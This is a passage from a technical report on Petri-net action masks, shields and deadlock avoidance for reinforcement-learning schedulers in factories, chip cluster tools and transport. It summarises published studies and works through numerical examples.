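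Uncontrollable transitions also limit what a control place can do. Suppose that the single machine from the start of the report drops its finished parts onto a shelf that holds two, and that a worker removes them now and then. The obvious rule is (parts on shelf) ≤ 2. The recipe −L·C gives its control place a −1 under "finish", so the place would have to stop a machine from finishing, which no controller can do. The rule has to act earlier:

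(part in machine) + (parts on shelf) ≤ 2

The −1 is now under "start" and there is a 0 under "finish", so the machine may start only if there will be room for the part.

Wang, You and colleagues study this kind of tightening in general in *Transformation From Legal-marking Set to Admissible-marking Set of Petri Nets* (2015). They call a marking *legal* if it satisfies the rule, and *admissible* if uncontrollable transitions alone can never lead from it to a marking that breaks the rule. The marking with two parts on the shelf and a third in the machine is legal but not admissible. To find the admissible markings, they start with the set of legal markings, take one uncontrollable transition at a time, and remove the markings from which it can lead out of the set. They stop when no transition removes any more markings.

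Sometimes no single linear rule describes the result. Suppose an assembly station starts by itself as soon as it has one part from each of two feeders, and its output tray holds k products. The station can add as many products as the emptier feeder has parts, so the admissible markings are those where

tray + feeder 1 ≤ k, or tray + feeder 2 ≤ k

Control places enforce all their rules at once, so together they can express "and" but not this "or". A designer who uses only one of the two rules gets a supervisor that is safe but blocks too much. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier, simpler method has this weakness because it finds only part of the admissible set. A mask avoids the problem because it is software and can test any condition, including an "or".

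### The same computation as a game

The game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve to compute a shield leads to the same kind of calculation. They combine two automata, one that keeps track of the safety rule and one that describes what the plant can do. In each turn the plant chooses the next observation, and the controller answers with an action. The *winning region* W contains every game state from which the controller can keep to the rule for ever, provided the plant behaves as the model allows. In game state g, after observation l, the shield permits

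{ a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }

where δ gives the next game state. For the hot water tank, the game has 602 states, and most of them are winning. Besides the upper limit of 93 litres for opening the valve, the calculation produces a lower limit: the controller may not close the valve below 4 litres, because up to 3 litres can flow out before it may open the valve again.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks only the actions it must. For every blocked action, there is a plant consistent with the model and all observations so far in which the action leads to a violation with nonzero probability, whatever the learner does afterwards. Permitting more actions therefore requires a more precise model.

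They also prove that the shield always leaves at least one action. In a factory this guarantee is weak, because the one remaining action may be "wait". If the only rule is that two jobs must never share a resource, a deadlocked factory satisfies it. The designer has to list the deadlocks as forbidden states or use the procedure above, whose third step finds them.

Both approaches assume that the learner has access to the shield's current state. In the tank example, the permitted actions depend on how long ago the valve last switched, so Alshiekh and colleagues give the learner the shield's state as an additional input.

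### Masks that depend on the past

Some rules are easier to state in terms of what has already happened. A food plant might allow an oven to start a nut-free batch only if someone has cleaned it since the last batch with nuts. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Action Masking* (2024), write such rules in a temporal logic that can refer only to the past. Its two basic operators are "in the previous step" and "since". The designer writes one condition for each action. For the water tank, the controller may open the valve if

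- the level is at most 93 litres, and
- if the valve is closed, it was also closed in the previous two steps.

To evaluate a condition, the program needs only the current observations and the truth value that each part of the condition had one step earlier, so it doesn't have to store the plant's history. The computation per step grows with the length of the conditions but not with the time the plant has been running. Varricchione and colleagues prove that a learner that receives these truth values as additional inputs can still learn the best policy that obeys the mask. A Petri net can store the same information in extra places, for example one that gains a token when someone cleans the oven and loses it when a batch with nuts starts.

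Given the same information as a shield, these masks can express everything the shield can. They also take less computation. The time to compute a shield can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the rule, whereas the number of additional inputs for a past-time mask grows only linearly. But masks take less computation because the designer has already worked out the conditions. Alshiekh and colleagues' program calculated the limit of 93 litres, whereas Varricchione and colleagues wrote it into the condition. In the four-resource factory, a designer who had noticed the first deadlock could write "line 2 may enter R4 only if line 1 is not in R3". A designer who had overlooked it would get a mask that enforces every written rule and still permits the deadlock. Varricchione and colleagues therefore recommend their method where the safety rules translate directly into conditions on actions,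 or where nobody has a model of the plant.

They tested it on two simulated tasks. In one, a robot served drinks and snacks at a party where it must not give alcohol to children or serve anyone the same kind of item twice. The robot's own inputs didn't show who was a child or whom it had already served, but the mask had separate inputs that did. The masked robot learnt faster than one that only received extra reward for following the rules. The robot without the mask broke the rules a median of 164.5 times. In the other task, a boat was supposed to sail laps, but the unmasked learner went back and forth over one checkpoint because this earned more reward. With a mask that allowed each direction only after the correct checkpoint, the learner sailed proper laps.

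### What an exact answer costs

The backward procedure is easy for 26 markings. In a real plant, the exponential growth in markings may make it infeasible, and better algorithms can't remove the difficulty altogether. *Deadlock avoidance for sequential resource allocation systems* (2001) calls a state safe if some order of allocating resources completes every job. It proves that deciding whether a state is safe is NP-complete, even if each step of a job needs only one unit of one resource, as in the four-resource factory. No known algorithm solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the plant. The proof concerns the worst case, and the paper also describes types of plant for which the question is easy. Nazeem and Reveliotis add that computing the maximally permissive policy can be NP-hard too, but they regard this as a reason to look for efficient ways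 of using the policy rather than to give up on it.

When the exact answer takes too long to compute, engineers can use a cautious test instead. The best known is the banker's algorithm, which comes from computer operating systems. Bagheri and colleagues report that researchers have adapted it to factories with unreliable machines. In its basic form, it permits an action only if the jobs could then finish one at a time, each running to completion while the others wait. The test is fast and prevents deadlock, but it rejects some safe states.

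Suppose that, in the four-resource factory, line 1 has jobs in R1 and R2, line 2 has a job in R4, and R3 is idle. This state is safe because the line 2 job can move to R3, which frees R4 for the job in R2, and after that everything can finish. The banker's algorithm still refuses every step into this state, because no job can finish while the others stand still. Both line 1 jobs need R4, and the line 2 job needs R1. The two control places allow the state, so here the banker's algorithm restricts the factory more than they do without making it any safer.

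Another way to reduce the work is to design a small supervisor for each rule. Each supervisor then needs to cover only the machines its rule concerns, but supervisors that are individually correct can still block the plant when combined. *Nonblocking Modular Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a production line in which machine 1 puts parts into a buffer that holds four. Machine 2 takes parts from this buffer and puts them into a second one that holds two. A test unit takes parts from the second buffer and returns those that fail to the first. Each buffer has its own supervisor to prevent overflow. When both buffers are full, machine 1 cannot start because the first buffer has no room, and machine 2 cannot start because the second has none. The test unit cannot start either, because a part might fail and need a place in the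 first buffer. The line is therefore permanently blocked, even though each supervisor enforces its own rule correctly.

The paper uses reinforcement learning to supply the missing coordination. The learner receives a penalty whenever the simulated line gets stuck, and uses these penalties to estimate a value for every controllable event in every state it visits. A clustering algorithm then splits the values into high and low groups, and the final supervisor permits the events in the high group. On the production line, this supervisor left 72 states reachable, as many as the exact maximally permissive one, compared with 56 for an earlier learning method. In a workcell with five AGVs, it left 3,558 states reachable, about 81% of the exact supervisor's 4,406, compared with 481 for the earlier method.

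The learnt supervisor gives the plant most of the freedom it could have, but the learning doesn't guarantee that the plant avoids deadlocks. That depends on a threshold for how close the values must be before the supervisor permits everything. The researchers raised this threshold until deadlocks appeared, at 0.88 for the production line and 0.32 for the AGVs. To know where to stop, they had to check the reachable states of the finished system, and that task becomes too large in a big plant.

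### When each agent has its own mask

He and colleagues train a separate agent for each production line. Each agent receives only its own part of the marking and has its own mask, so the agents can work without communicating after training. During training, a second network uses information from all the lines to estimate how well production is going.

Two actions that are each allowed can be impossible together. Suppose line 1 has a job in R1, line 2 has a job in R4, and R3 is idle. Both masks allow a move into R3, but "R3 idle" has only one token. The program by He and colleagues rejects any joint action that would make the number of tokens in a place negative, and during training it subtracts a penalty from every agent's reward. Each agent can always choose to do nothing, partly so that it can give way. In tests that left out one part of the reward at a time, the conflict penalty helped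 the agents complete more schedules early in training, although the agents eventually learnt to complete them with or without it.

After training, only the rejection remains. A rejected action does not change the marking or anything else the agents observe, so if both agents always took their most likely action, they would run into the same conflict at every step.

A joint action can also be executable but cause deadlock. Suppose job 1 is in R1 and job 2 is still waiting. The factory stays safe if only job 1 moves to R3 or only job 2 enters R4, but it deadlocks if both happen in the same step. The net allows the combination because the moves use different resources and no place runs short of tokens. Even a safety mask for each agent would allow it, because each mask is computed as if the other line stood still. With the control place in the net, both moves need its single token, so the program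 would reject the combination as an ordinary conflict. The agents could also choose in turn, with the program firing each choice in the net before it computes the next mask, but then they need a common record of the marking.

Clavel and colleagues describe a car factory in which one station makes engines, another makes windscreens, and a third builds the body and fits both. Each part comes in versions A and B, and there is room for one finished part of each version. Suppose the stations have finished a B engine and an A windscreen, and have then started another of each. The third station starts the body of an A car, which needs an A engine, but the engine station is stuck with a second B engine that it has no room to put down. The windscreen station is stuck in the same way. The factory deadlocks even though the stations share no machines and every step was enabled. A control place can prevent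 the deadlock, but it has to supply tokens to both the engine station and the body station, so neither can decide alone. Clavel and colleagues see this dependence as the main drawback of control places in spread-out plants.

Clavel and colleagues instead let a station start a task only when everything the whole task needs is available, including room for the result. Under this rule, the engine station in the example could not have begun the second B engine. Each station can check the rule alone, so the rule would fit into a separate mask for each agent. In factories with more complicated links between tasks, this rule alone can block too much or even cause new standstills, so Clavel and colleagues add a second Petri net that controls which tasks may start.

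### How the scheduling agents performed

He and colleagues mask only the actions that the model cannot execute, and use neither control places nor a backward search. An agent that runs into a deadlock waits until the episode reaches its step limit and then receives a large penalty. The agents must therefore learn to avoid deadlocks, much as an unmasked controller must learn to avoid forbidden actions.

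Their combined actions help, however. In each one, the agent chooses an explicit transition, and implicit transitions fire only to enable it. The *basis reachability graph* contains only the markings at which the agents make a choice. With one job per line, it has 11 markings instead of 26. At these markings, job 1 can be in four states (waiting, in R2, in R3 or done) and job 2 in three (waiting, in R3 or done). That gives 12 combinations, and excluding the one with both jobs in R3 leaves 11.

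The deadlock is not among the 11. Entering R4 is an implicit transition for line 2, so a line 2 job enters R4 only as part of a move to R3. The mask allows this move only if R3 is free or the same action can free it. Both of the factory's deadlocks require a line 2 job to be stopped in R4, so neither can occur between decisions, however many jobs there are. In this factory, the choice of implicit transitions prevents the same deadlocks as the two control places.

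But He and colleagues chose it to make the graph smaller, not to prevent deadlocks, and a different choice can allow deadlocks again. In one alternative they tried, entering R4 is a separate action. Job 2 can then stop in R4 while job 1 goes to R3, and the mask allows both moves. The trained agents still finished all their jobs in that test, but because of their training rather than the mask. He and colleagues claim only that the smaller graph "decreases the occurrence of deadlock states".

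With five jobs on each line, training reduced the makespan from 361 to 287 time units. R4 has to process all ten jobs, five for 27 units and five for 26, so no schedule can be shorter than 265. The agents' schedule was therefore at most about 8% longer than the optimum. When the agents had to choose every transition separately, training reduced the makespan only to 323, which He and colleagues attribute to the longer series of decisions.

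The main test used 36 benchmark problems with random disturbances. One to five new jobs arrived during the run, machines broke down and were repaired, and customers cancelled jobs. Each method ran 20 times on each problem. The agents with combined actions had the lowest average makespan on all 36, and each decision took less than half a second. On the first 20 problems, their makespans were on average 4.5% shorter than those of agents that chose every transition separately, 8.1% shorter than with the rule "shortest job first", and 14.1% shorter than with "longest job first". On the other 16, which had more lines and resources, the average improvement was 9.4%.

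The agents won on every problem, which is good evidence that they beat simple rules but weaker evidence that their schedules are close to the best possible, because the comparison includes no search method or lower bound. Their relative advantage also shrinks on long schedules. Across the first five problems, the makespan rose from 386 to 2,755 while the agents saved 27 to 50 time units compared with "shortest job first", so the saving fell from 11% to 1%.

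He and colleagues did not test a safety mask or report the number of deadlocks for the 36 problems, so their experiments don't show what a mask would have added. It might have shortened training by keeping the agents out of states from which an episode could no longer succeed. It would also have covered situations that training missed, some of which are likely to arise from random breakdowns and cancellations.

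## What must be modelled in a factory?

The four-resource factory contains only jobs and machines. In a real factory, a job may also have to wait because no vehicle is free to fetch it, its cutting tool is at another machine, or its machine has broken down. A mask can account for these delays only if the net models their causes. A group at the South Westphalia University of Applied Sciences in Germany added these causes step by step in three studies and trained a masked controller in each.

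### From a job list to a net

In a job shop, each job needs a fixed series of operations on particular machines, and different jobs visit the machines in different orders. Job A might need machine 2 for 14 minutes and then machine 1 for 6. In a coloured timed net, each operation is a token. The token's colour is the machine the operation needs, and the token also carries the job's name and the processing time. Job A becomes a queue of two tokens, (A, machine 2, 14) and (A, machine 1, 6).

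In their study of breakdowns, Lassoued and colleagues move each token through the net as follows:

1. The controller fires "select job A", which takes the first token from the job's queue and puts it in a routing buffer.
2. A transition that accepts only the colour "machine 2" moves the token to that machine's buffer.
3. If machine 2 is idle, "start" fires by itself and moves the token to the processing place.
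4. "Finish" fires once the token has spent 14 minutes there, and machine 2 is idle again.

Only the first of these steps needs a decision, so the controller has one action per job, however many operations the job has. The colours keep the net small. A problem with 15 jobs and 15 machines has 225 operations, but the net needs only a queue for each job and a few places for each machine. By contrast, *Scheduling of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Based on Place-Timed Petri Nets* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives every operation on a job's route its own place, with the processing time attached.

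The queue alone does not keep a job's operations in order. If the controller could select job A twice in a row, the second operation might start on machine 1 while the part was still on machine 2. One way to prevent this is to add a place called "job A free". The transition "select job A" removes the token from this place and "finish" returns it, so the mask blocks "select job A" until the current operation finishes.

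### What the mask did in PetriRL

*Introducing PetriRL* (Lassoued and Schwung, 2024) began with a plain job shop. The controller assigned operations to machines, and the net enabled an assignment only if the operation was waiting, the machine was idle and the colours matched. At any moment, the net enabled about 10% of the actions. The program asked the controller for a decision only when an idle machine had work it could take, which happened in 9% of the clock steps. Otherwise it let the clock run. The controller could also stand by, for example to keep a machine free for a better job. A reward penalty of 0.1 was meant to stop it from standing by all the time.

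Lassoued and Schwung measured the effect of the mask by counting how many decisions the trained controller needed to complete all the jobs. On a problem with 15 jobs and 15 machines, it needed 225 with the mask and about 2,200 without. The problem has 225 operations, so the masked controller wasted no decisions. The unmasked controller needed about ten times as many, which is roughly what choosing at random would require when one action in ten is enabled. It therefore seems to have learned little about which actions were possible, despite three million training steps. On a problem with 30 jobs and 20 machines, the unmasked controller did not learn at all.

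The mask made learning faster, but it did not make the schedules any more valid. The simulated factory was the net itself, and the net's firing rule kept schedules valid by preventing disabled transitions from firing, with or without a mask. When the unmasked controller chose a disabled transition, nothing happened and the controller lost a step. Physical safety was not at stake, because there were no real machines.

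On eight standard problems from the Taillard benchmark, the controller's makespan was 2.5% to 19.2% shorter than that of the best of six dispatching rules, such as "shortest job first". On newly generated problems, it ranged from 23.2% shorter to 0.3% longer. The controller also beat three other learned schedulers on six of the eight standard problems, but this comparison is less reliable because Lassoued and Schwung trained the controller on these eight problems, the first in each size group. Also, most of the rivals' figures are not whole numbers. Every schedule for these problems has a whole-number length, so those figures must be averages over several runs or problems. A search method that combines a genetic algorithm with tabu search found a schedule 11% shorter than the controller's on the smallest problem and 6% shorter on the largest, but did worse on the other six.

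The mask also let one controller handle factories of different sizes. Lassoued and Schwung trained the controller on 100 jobs and 20 machines, and left some job queues empty for smaller problems. An empty queue has no enabled transitions, so the mask removed the unused actions. The makespans were on average 0.7% longer than those of controllers trained for each size.

### Vehicles, tools and empty journeys

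In their study of AGVs and shared tools, Lassoued and colleagues added more blocks between the job queues and the machines. The table lists what each part of the factory adds to the net, including the breakdowns and late jobs from the other 2026 study.

| Part of the factory | Places | Transitions | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and machines | job queues; buffer, "idle" and "working" for each machine | select job, route, start, finish | machine and time for each operation |
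| AGVs | buffer, "idle" and "carrying" for each AGV | select AGV, load, unload | travel time between each pair of machines |
| Empty travel | "relocating" for each AGV | arrive at next pick-up | position of the AGV and of its next part |
| Tools | tool requests, tools ready at a machine | sort requests by tool; "start" now also needs the tool | tool for each operation |
| Tool transporters | the same as for AGVs | load, unload, relocate | a separate table of travel times |
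| Breakdowns | none | none; a signal from outside disables "start" | distributions of failure and repair times |
| Late jobs | planned jobs | release | distribution of arrival times |

When the net includes tools, the "select job" transition produces two tokens. One represents the part, which travels by AGV, and the other represents a request for the tool, which goes to the tool transporters. The machine can start only when it is idle, the part has arrived and the tool is ready. There is only one tool of each type, so two operations that need the same tool cannot run at the same time, even on different machines.

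The controller decides only which job goes next and which AGV carries it. The other transitions fire by themselves. The controller makes the two choices separately, so 15 jobs and two AGVs give 15 + 2 = 17 actions. Choosing a job and an AGV together would give 15 × 2 = 30.

Empty travel is harder to model than loaded travel. The job's route determines the loaded journeys, but the length of an empty one depends on which part the AGV fetches next, which the controller may not have chosen yet. In that case, the net uses the longest travel time in the table. The resulting schedule can be too slow, but it never has an AGV arriving sooner than it can. To avoid the delay, Lassoued and colleagues copy the net and run the current policy forward until the AGV has a next part, so that it can set off early. On ten small problems, this reduced the average makespan from 112 to 102. The forecast is exact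 only because nothing in this simulation is random, and after an unexpected breakdown the AGV might be waiting at the wrong machine.

These ten problems had five to eight jobs, four machines and two AGVs. The trained controller had an average makespan of 102, compared with 125 for the best combination of simple rules for choosing jobs and AGVs. The best search method, symbiotic organisms search, reached 97, about 5% below the controller, but took an average of 217 seconds per problem, compared with the controller's 0.24.

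On larger problems, with 15 to 100 jobs, the controller's schedules were 17% to 29% shorter than the search method's with AGVs alone, and 33% to 44% shorter with tools as well. But Lassoued and colleagues stopped the search after ten minutes, and on the smallest of these problems a full search had taken 31 hours. The results therefore show that the controller is better when a schedule is needed within minutes, but not that its schedules are close to the best possible.

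If the net had left out tools, the controller would have started jobs without accounting for the bottleneck in tool transport, and its plans would have been far too optimistic. For 30 jobs and 15 machines, the controller's makespan was 2,436 with AGVs alone and 5,499 with tools. Machines waited for tools because the five tool transporters could not keep up.

As in PetriRL, the mask mainly made learning faster. The rules and the search method chose from the same list of enabled actions as the controller, so their schedules were equally valid. The net also does little to ensure physical safety. It includes a travel time for each pair of machines but no aisles, so a valid schedule can send two AGVs towards each other in the same aisle.

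### Buffers with no limit

None of the three studies limits the capacity of its buffers. A finished part can therefore always leave its machine, so it never blocks that machine while waiting for the next machine to be free. This rules out the kind of deadlock that occurred in the four-resource factory. A feasibility mask may be enough in such a simulation, but its success there is not evidence that it would prevent deadlock on a production line where buffers can fill up.

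A modeller can limit the number of parts in a buffer by adding a place called "free slots" with one token for each slot. Sending a part to the buffer takes a token, and removing the part returns it. The program has to reserve the slot before the previous machine starts, because "finish" is uncontrollable, as in the shelf example.

Deadlock can occur if a machine must reserve a slot in the next machine's buffer before it starts a job. Suppose two machines each have an input buffer with k slots, and some jobs go from machine 1 to machine 2 while others go the opposite way. If both buffers are full of parts that must go to the other machine next, neither machine can start. This takes 2k jobs, so a supervisor can prevent it by never allowing more than 2k − 1 jobs in the system at once. With more machines, the rule is harder to find by hand, and the modeller needs the control places or the backward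 search from the previous section.

Shared tools can cause deadlock even with unlimited buffers. Suppose each machine must take its parts in order of arrival. Machine 1's first part needs tool X and its second needs tool Y, while machine 2's first part needs Y and its second needs X. If the transporters have delivered the tools for the second parts, Y is at machine 1 and X is at machine 2, so neither machine can start its first part. One way to avoid this is to let each machine take any waiting part whose tool has arrived.

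### Breakdowns and late jobs

In their study of breakdowns, Lassoued and colleagues draw the time to each failure from a Weibull distribution. At age t, the failure rate is

h(t) = (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1)

where η sets the time scale and β determines how the rate changes with age. With β = 1 the rate is constant. With β = 2 it doubles when the age doubles, as one might expect of a part that wears out, and with β below 1 it falls, as for new equipment with early faults. Repair times follow a normal distribution.

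A breakdown disables the machine's "start" transition and stops the clock of any operation in progress. After the repair, the operation continues where it stopped:

actual time = planned time + time under repair

In one simulated schedule, an operation planned for 14 time steps took 18 because the machine was down for four. The model assumes that the half-finished part survives the breakdown. If a furnace fails, the part inside may be scrap, and the net would need a transition that removes it and perhaps orders a replacement. The model also assumes that the program is notified of each breakdown immediately, whereas in a real factory a sensor or a worker has to report it.

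The net holds the operations of late-arriving jobs in a separate place until a "release" transition fires. The intervals between releases follow a gamma distribution, which can represent both regular arrivals and bursts.

Lassoued and colleagues compared the controller with twelve dispatching rules. They ran each method 100 times on each problem, with the same random events for all methods. On 20 small problems with breakdowns, the controller matched or beat the best rule on 19. Its average makespan was 84.8, compared with 87.5 for the average rule and 85.5 for the best rule on each problem.

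The advantage was smaller on larger problems. The controller's average makespan was 3,002, compared with an average of 3,031 across the rules and 3,023 for the best rule, which picks the job with the most operations left. The gap of 21 between the controller and the best rule is smaller than the confidence interval of about 27 that Lassoued and colleagues report, although a run-by-run comparison might show the difference more clearly. Three of the rules did better than the controller in two of the eight size groups. When jobs also arrived at random, on problems with six to nine jobs, the controller was about 2% better than the rules on average.

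All the rules of thumb also used the mask, so these figures measure only what learning adds to them, which is little. To test the mask itself, Lassoued and colleagues trained a controller without it and replaced each invalid choice with a random valid one. Over five million steps, this controller earned less reward than the masked one, and its reward fluctuated more. Both controllers produced valid schedules, so here too the benefit of the mask was better learning.

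Different rewards worked best in the two 2026 studies. In the study with AGVs, a penalty for idle machines led to makespans about 5% shorter than a reward based only on the final makespan. In the study with breakdowns, the final-makespan reward worked better.

### Training the network to imitate the mask

Lassoued and colleagues also propose a way for the network to learn the net's rules, so that it depends less on an external mask. During training they add a penalty to the quantity that the network tries to minimise:

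L = λ × (sum of π(a|s) over all invalid actions a)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They don't use it for breakdowns, because a breakdown is an outside event and the controller gains nothing by learning to predict the mask for it.

In the earlier example with two machines, the network gave "start A", "start B" and "wait" the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and "start A" was invalid. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.665 and its gradient with respect to the three logits is (0.223, −0.163, −0.060). Training moves the logits in the direction opposite to the gradient, so "start A" becomes less likely and the other two more likely. The penalty has to be calculated from the probabilities before masking, because masking sets the probability of "start A" to zero, which makes the penalty and its gradient zero too.

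A controller restricted by a Petri net doesn't have to try an action to learn that it is invalid, as it would if invalid actions only reduced its reward. The Petri net supplies the complete list of invalid actions in every state that the controller visits during training.

An imitated mask still carries no guarantee. The softmax gives every action with a finite logit some probability, and the penalty weakens as this probability falls. At 0.001, the gradient for "start A" is only about 0.001. If the network gives invalid actions a total probability of 0.001 at each decision, the chance of at least one invalid choice in a schedule of 225 decisions is

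1 − 0.999²²⁵ ≈ 0.20

The controller could always take the most likely action instead of choosing at random. But then someone would have to show that an invalid action is never the most likely one in any reachable marking, including markings that never occurred in training. If the modeller changes the net, for example because a machine can no longer do an operation, a real mask changes at once, while the neural network has to be retrained.

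Lassoued and colleagues do not report how a controller trained with this penalty performs once the external mask is switched off. Zabounidis and colleagues tested a similar idea in the game Craftax, where a network that predicted the mask kept most of its return without the true mask. In a factory, such training could reduce the harm if the mask briefly fails. This is not a reason to remove the mask, which is quick to compute.

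### Cluster tools

A cluster tool is a machine for making computer chips, in which a robot moves silicon wafers between the processing chambers around it. *ReflecSched* (2025), which uses cluster tools as its industrial example, explains that they are harder to schedule than an ordinary job shop because the robot has to remove each wafer promptly after processing, or the surface may oxidise or pick up chemical contamination. The *residence-time limit* is the longest time a wafer may wait in its chamber.

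In a cluster tool, a controller can ruin a wafer by leaving it in a chamber too long. The Petri net's marking shows that a wafer is in a chamber but not how long it has been there, so the state also needs a clock for each wafer.

A mask that enforces these limits has to look ahead. Suppose a robot with two arms takes 5 seconds to unload a wafer, 12 seconds to swap a finished wafer for a new one, and 2 seconds to move to the next chamber. Three chambers finish at the same moment, and each wafer must be out within 20 seconds. If the robot is already at the first chamber, it gets the first wafer out after 5 seconds and the second after 19, but the third only after 33. Once the chambers have finished, no sequence of moves can get all three wafers out in time. The mask would have had to delay the loading of the third chamber by at least 13 seconds. A feasibility mask would have allowed the robot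 to load it immediately, because the chamber was empty.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Dual-Arm Cluster Tools With Multifunctional Process Modules Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a masked controller for a dual-arm robot that moves wafers between chambers. Some of the chambers in their simulation can carry out two steps in a row, such as cleaning a wafer and coating it. The controller chooses the step whose chamber the robot should serve next. The mask removes impossible moves, such as unloading an empty chamber or loading a full one. It comes from handwritten rules, not a Petri net, and does not enforce residence-time limits. Zhu and colleagues record the longest wait in each schedule and use it to choose between ways of assigning the chambers.

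In one example, two assignments had the same makespan for 25 wafers, with longest waits of 275 and 304 seconds. A third took 9 seconds longer but reduced the longest wait to 146 seconds. This comparison is useful to an engineer, but it does not guarantee that any of the schedules stays within a given limit.

One of Zhu and colleagues' own checks shows why the limits on how long a wafer may stay in a chamber need a separate test. In one assignment, the tool starts a new wafer every 112 seconds and the third step has two chambers, so each chamber swaps wafers every 224 seconds. The swap takes 12 seconds, so each wafer stays in the chamber for 212 seconds. Processing takes 100 seconds and the limit in the check allows another 100, so the wafer stays 12 seconds too long. Zhu and colleagues list all these numbers but conclude that every stay is within its limit.

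For batches of up to nine wafers, the trained controller achieved the same makespan as an exact optimisation program. The program took 27 minutes to schedule nine wafers and found no solution for ten within an hour, whereas the controller took less than a second even for 25. A controller without the mask never learnt to complete a whole batch. However, it also lacked a second improvement, which replays the most informative experiences more often in training, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference was due to the mask.

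Researchers have used Petri nets for cluster tools for years, mostly to calculate schedules directly. *An Efficient Scheduling Method for Single-Arm Cluster Tools With Multifunctional Process Modules* builds a deadlock-free net to do this, and Gu, Wu and colleagues, in *Periodic Scheduling Optimization for Dual-Arm Cluster Tools*, use a net to find repeating schedules under residence-time limits. *Scheduling of Dual-Gripper Robotic Cells With Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to a masked controller because it trains a learner inside a Petri net of a similar robot cell. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to use a Petri net to mask a learned cluster-tool scheduler, with or without residence-time limits.

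Some learned controllers for whole chip factories use hard filters. In *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026) trained a controller in simulations of real production scenarios to choose which batch of wafers each free machine should process next. A filter changes the network's action probabilities so that the controller can take only actions that meet requirements such as avoiding corrosion. The reward also includes a penalty for corrosion violations, which encourages the network to learn the rule itself.

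The rules that such a filter has to enforce can be very detailed. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues, 2025) compares public test models with data from a real factory that has over 1,000 machines. The largest public model treats all machines in a group as interchangeable. In the real factory, some machines in a group cannot perform certain operations, processing times differ from machine to machine, and complicated rules determine which products can share a batch. A mask built on the public model's assumption would let the controller send wafers to a machine that cannot process them. Learning reduced lateness by up to 4% in the real factory, compared with more than 10% in the public models.

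## Which transport and warehouse problems fit?

A Petri-net mask suits transport problems in which vehicles compete for limited space. Trains, AGVs in warehouse aisles and crates on conveyors all hold one section of their route while they wait for the next. Jobs in the four-resource factory held machines in the same way. A net is less useful where vehicles rarely block each other and the hard part is deciding which vehicle does which task. It adds least in inventory control, where the limits are quantities and costs.

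### Two vehicles and one passing bay

A modeller builds the net by dividing the track or aisle into zones. Each zone has a place for the vehicles in it and a "free" place that limits their number, like the "free slots" of a factory buffer. A vehicle entering a zone takes one of its "free" tokens and returns one to the zone it left.

Suppose a single lane runs from a west depot to an east depot, with a passing bay in the middle. From west to east, the zones are W1, W2, the bay, E1 and E2. The bay holds two vehicles, every other zone holds one, and the depots hold any number. One vehicle drives east, another drives west, and neither can reverse.

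Each vehicle has seven positions (waiting, five zones, arrived), so the two vehicles have 49 combinations. Four are impossible because they put both vehicles in a zone with room for one, and two more are impossible because the vehicles would have had to drive through each other. Two of the remaining 43 are deadlocks. In one, the eastbound vehicle in E1 faces the westbound one in E2. In the other, they face each other in W1 and W2.

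| Eastbound vehicle | Westbound vehicle | Moves the net can execute | Moves a safety mask permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| bay | E2 | eastbound to E1, westbound to E1 | westbound to E1 |
| W1 | bay | eastbound to W2, westbound to W2 | eastbound to W2 |
| bay | waiting | eastbound to E1, westbound to E2 | either, but not both at once |

The rule for the east side is

(eastbound in E1) + (westbound in E2) ≤ 1

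and a control place with one token enforces it. The eastbound vehicle takes the token when it leaves the bay and returns it on reaching E2. The westbound vehicle takes it on entering E2 and returns it on reaching E1. The west side needs a matching rule.

If the east side had a third zone, E3, the vehicles could be in E1 and E3 with E2 free between them. One of them could still move, but they could no longer pass each other. The rule therefore has to stop any vehicle from entering the whole stretch while another is coming the other way.

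A third vehicle can cause a deadlock that neither rule prevents. Suppose two eastbound vehicles are in the bay when a westbound one enters E2. It can drive on to E1 but cannot enter the full bay, and the eastbound vehicles cannot leave because E1 is occupied. The net needs another rule that keeps a slot in the bay free for oncoming traffic.

A conveyor section is also a zone, but if the belt cannot stop, the move to the next section is an uncontrollable transition. The mask must then allow a crate onto the belt only if there is room further along, just as the machine in the earlier example could start only if the shelf had room for the finished part.

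### What railway interlocking leaves open

Railways already have something like a feasibility mask, called the interlocking. This control system reserves a route for one train at a time and allows only movements that are safe from collision and derailment (Luteberget, 2021, *Improving Online Railway Deadlock Detection using a Partial Order Reduction*). A learned dispatcher that sends its commands through a working interlocking can't make two trains collide.

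Like a human dispatcher, it can still cause a deadlock by sending trains along safe routes to positions from which they cannot continue. Luteberget reports that this is very rare in Europe, where short passenger trains dominate, but a more pressing problem in North America, where freight trains can be much longer. A train longer than a passing loop cannot use it to let another train by. To clear a deadlock, staff usually have to push or pull trains backwards.

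Luteberget's program takes the current positions of the trains and determines whether any series of movements would bring them all to their destinations. It needs the length of each train. It ignores speeds and braking distances, because they affect only how long a plan takes. The program writes the problem as a logical formula, with variables such as "train 3 holds route 12 after step 2", and passes it to a SAT solver, which searches for values that make the formula true. It starts with plans of one step and adds steps until it finds a plan or proves that none exists.

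Proving that no plan exists is the slow part, because the solver also has to rule out plans in which trains advance one short route at a time. Luteberget therefore requires every movement to happen as early as possible. After the first step, a train may continue onto a new route only if another train was blocking that route one step earlier. This rule excludes only slower versions of plans it still allows. In an example with four stations, it reduced the steps needed to prove a deadlock from 26 to 4.

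The program answered within 0.2 seconds on all 20 test cases, which had 14 to 70 routes and two to seven trains. An earlier method, run on different hardware, had exceeded its 60-second limit on seven of those cases. The program took 0.28 seconds on an artificial line with 100 stations, 800 routes and two trains.

A safety mask could use this program to check the position after each move that the interlocking would allow. Luteberget suggests similar feedback for dispatching programs that use rules of thumb. The program is fast enough for live operation, where the situation changes every few seconds or minutes. Training is more demanding because a million checks would take about 53 hours at 0.19 seconds each, the longest time in the 20 test cases.

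### Planning only part of the journey

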